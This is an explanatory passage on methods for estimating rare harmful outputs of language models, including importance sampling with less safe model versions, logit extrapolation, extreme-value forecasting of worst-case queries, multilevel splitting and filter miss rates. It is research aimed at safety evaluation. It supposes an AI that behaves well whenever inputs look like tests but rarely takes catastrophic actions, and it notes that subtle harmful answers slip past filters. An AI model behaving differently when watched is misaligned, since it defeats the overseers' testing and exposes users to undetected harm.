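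Suppose that 1 of 100 partial answers looks promising, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. Resampling replaces the promising answer with 50 copies weighted 0.0002 each, and replaces the other 99 with 50 draws from them weighted 0.0198 each, so the total weight is still 1. The estimate is unbiased however the developer groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it vary more from run to run.

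Liu and colleagues compared this method with Angell and colleagues' method on a small model that writes children's stories. For one story opening, 13 of about a million direct samples were toxic, a rate of 0.00124%. Each run in the table used 14,336 samples. The last row shows what direct sampling would give at the 0.00124% rate.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
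|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | 0.00167% | 0.00372% | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, groups from activations, then toxicity scores | 0.00129% | 0.00200% | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 0.00214% | 0.00700% | 91.2% |
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 0.00124% | 0.00294% | 84% |

The random groups show how misleading an unbiased method can be, since more than nine runs in ten returned zero for an event that does happen. The differences between the averages are weak evidence. Over the 40 runs Liu and colleagues report, the average for Angell and colleagues' method has a standard error of about 0.0006 percentage points, which is larger than that average's distance from the reference. The gain over direct sampling was also modest. Compared with direct sampling, the better weighted ensemble had about half the variance, while Angell and colleagues' method had a larger variance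 but returned zero much less often.

With 1,024 samples per run on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues' method gave average estimates that were 31% too low for disinformation, 44% too low for harassment, and more than double the true rate for illegal goods. The weighted ensemble's average estimates were within 26% of the true rate for all three. These harms were not very rare, with rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more common ones, direct sampling with the same budget would have had a standard error per run of 16% to 19% of the true rate, so neither method was clearly worth using.

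The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, which raised the true rate from 0.0044% to 0.029%, and reused their existing samples. Angell and colleagues' method then gave an estimate 58% too low, because it had searched for stories that met the stricter definition. The weighted ensembles that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

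### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Logit path extrapolation, published in 2026, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't use weights. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The method mixes the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe

The mixture is the less safe model at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The developer measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common. Once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly with α, so the developer extends the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.5, 3% at 0.7 and 0.3% at 0.9, the line gives about 0.095% for the original model.

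A test compared methods for identifying which harmful requests Qwen 3 4B would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. It used requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and a version of the model with the refusal direction removed. Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while needing up to 30 times fewer responses, and it did better than importance sampling.

This 30-fold saving isn't comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report. The 30-fold figure measures how well a method ranks requests, and a method that estimated every rate at a hundredth of its true value would rank them equally well. The importance sampling in this test also drew its answers directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and switching that bring the two models closer together.

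The straight line was observed for one pair of models and may not continue. Suppose one kind of harmful answer falls along the line to a rate of 1 in a million at α = 1, while another has a rate of 1 in 100,000 in both models. The second kind is too rare to notice at the values of α where the developer can measure harmful answers. The line then predicts a total rate of 1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million. A confidence interval around the fitted line would not account for this error, because the data contain no sign of it.

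### Forecasting the worst of many queries

All these methods estimate the failure rate for one request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for predicting how likely the worst of many untested requests is to produce the unwanted behaviour. The paper calls this likelihood the request's elicitation probability. A developer measures it for a small sample of requests and uses the highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set.

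The forecast uses extreme value theory. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that far enough into the tail the share of queries scoring above ψ satisfies

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. When p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies its exponent by a constant factor. For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has about 10⁻⁴, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase. The forecast for the worst query is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) in 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) in 100,000.

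Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, instead of judging whole answers.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer could not tell beforehand which forecasts these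 would be.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports a better result for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% within a factor of ten. In multiple-choice tests of behaviours such as power-seeking, the average error in the worst query's probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

Without the assumed line, if the elicitation probabilities are exact and 1,000 queries are independent draws from the traffic, the developer can certify only that at most 0.3% of queries are worse than the worst one tested. That allows about 270 worse queries among 90,000, with no limit on how much worse they are. Jones and colleagues also assume that the tested queries resemble later ones and that attackers don't adapt. They warn that fitting only ten values makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the sample.

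Angell and colleagues later used importance-sampling estimates of actual harmful answers in this kind of forecast. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70% and found good agreement. This was an easier test because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, and random splitting put rewordings of the same request in both.

### Estimating failures without finding one

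Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need an example of a harmful answer, since a search may never find one. It focuses mainly on AI systems that behave well whenever their input looks like a test. Such a system might take catastrophic actions so rarely that no search would find one, but it would still take them more often than a harmless system, and an estimate of the rate might reveal the difference.

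The centre's proposal treats the model and a catastrophe detector as one large network, whose final output is 1 if the detector finds the model's action catastrophic. The simplest version approximates the activations in each layer with a bell curve:

1. Describe the inputs by their means, spreads and correlations.
2. Calculate the means, spreads and correlations that the next layer would produce, and replace its real distribution with a bell curve that has the same values.
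3. Continue to the last layer, and read off the probability that the output is 1.

Alignment Research Center's methods can give a positive estimate even if nobody has seen a failure. The centre's example is a detector that reacts only when 20 features are all unusually strong. If each is strong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a hidden cause that occurs once in a million inputs makes all 20 strong at once, the true rate is at least 10⁻⁶. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of at least 10³⁴, and ordinary data would probably not contain the cause. The centre acknowledges that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

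Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on a simpler problem: estimating how often a model's most likely next token is a particular rare one when inputs are drawn at random. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, and usually returns zero if it finds none. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand activations give a million combinations, so the method can estimate rates well below 1 in 1,000. It assumes the two parts are independent, but in real activations they may not be.

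Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this assumption with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw many activations from a distribution fitted to real ones.
2. Score each by how close the target token comes to being the model's choice, and set a threshold that a fixed share of them reach, such as a tenth.
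3. Discard the rest, copy the survivors, and move the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold and typical of the fitted distribution.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the event, then multiply the shares together.

Multiplying the shares from six stages, each one tenth, gives a rate of 1 in a million. Errors multiply too, so if every share is estimated 20% too low, the final estimate will be about a quarter of the true rate. The idealised algorithm is unbiased, but only for the fitted distribution. If real activations have heavier tails than that distribution, the estimate will be too low however many stages and samples the developer uses.

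Parulekar and Liu tested small models on tokens with rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. To compare methods, they devised a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

loss = ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, from t = q to t = p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite, and the parameter a controls whether overestimates or underestimates are penalized more. The table gives the loss for estimates that are off by a factor of ten, with ε set to zero and the effect of the event's rarity removed.

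| Value of a | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When both errors were penalized about equally, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could win, because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor may prefer that tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that the true rate is below the estimate. Parulekar and Liu could score the methods only because they knew the true rates, which a developer facing a new kind of failure would not know.

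### Harmful and passed by the filter

For a detector of harmful text, the relevant event is a harmful answer that the detector passes. Importance sampling needs only one more factor to estimate its rate. Let a(x) be 1 if the filter passes answer x and 0 if it blocks it. The undetected harm rate for one request is then

estimate = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) a(xᵢ), summed over the k answers

Dividing this by the estimated rate of all harmful answers gives the miss rate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers from a less safe version are harmful:

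| Harmful answers | Number | Weight of each | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 396 | 0.00025 | 0.000099 |
| Passed | 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |

The filter missed 1% of the less safe version's harmful answers. The missed kind makes up a larger share of the harmful answers from the original model, which is the one in use, so the filter's estimated miss rate there is 0.00001/0.000109, or 9.2%. A developer who applied the exact binomial bound to the raw counts would get an upper limit of 2.3%, which is valid only for the less safe version.

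The weighted estimate corrects this mismatch only for kinds of harm that appear in the sample. Removing a model's refusals probably produces mostly blunt harmful answers, which a filter catches easily. Subtle answers are more likely to pass, and if the less safe version rarely writes them, the estimate will usually be too low, for the reason given in the earlier example. A developer could make the less safe version favour answers that are both harmful and likely to pass, but would need a way to recognise such answers during the search. The weighted ensemble might be easier to adapt, since it could group partial answers by both harmfulness and filter score.

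The labels must also come from a judge that is independent of the filter. If the same classifier filtered and labeled the answers with the same threshold, no answer that passed the filter could be labeled harmful, so the estimate would always be zero. A single wrong label can also inflate the estimate. If the judge marked one harmless answer with a weight of 1 as harmful, it would add 0.001 to an estimate from 1,000 samples.

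As of October 2026, no published study appears to have made this estimate with a less safe version of a model. Angell and colleagues suggest using their method to evaluate safeguards, but they tested models without filters. The nearest attempt is by Ziegler and colleagues, who used weighting, a form of importance sampling, for their injury filter. But they drew the weighted sentences from the ordinary model, so the method did not make rare misses more common in the sample.

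Even if a method could measure the exact rate of undetected harm for each request, the operator would still have to choose which requests to measure. To estimate the rate for a whole service, the operator has to average over what users actually ask. If 1 request in 10,000 has a 1% chance of producing undetected harm and the rest have none, the overall rate is 1 in a million. A random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and the estimated rate would then be zero even if every measurement were exact.
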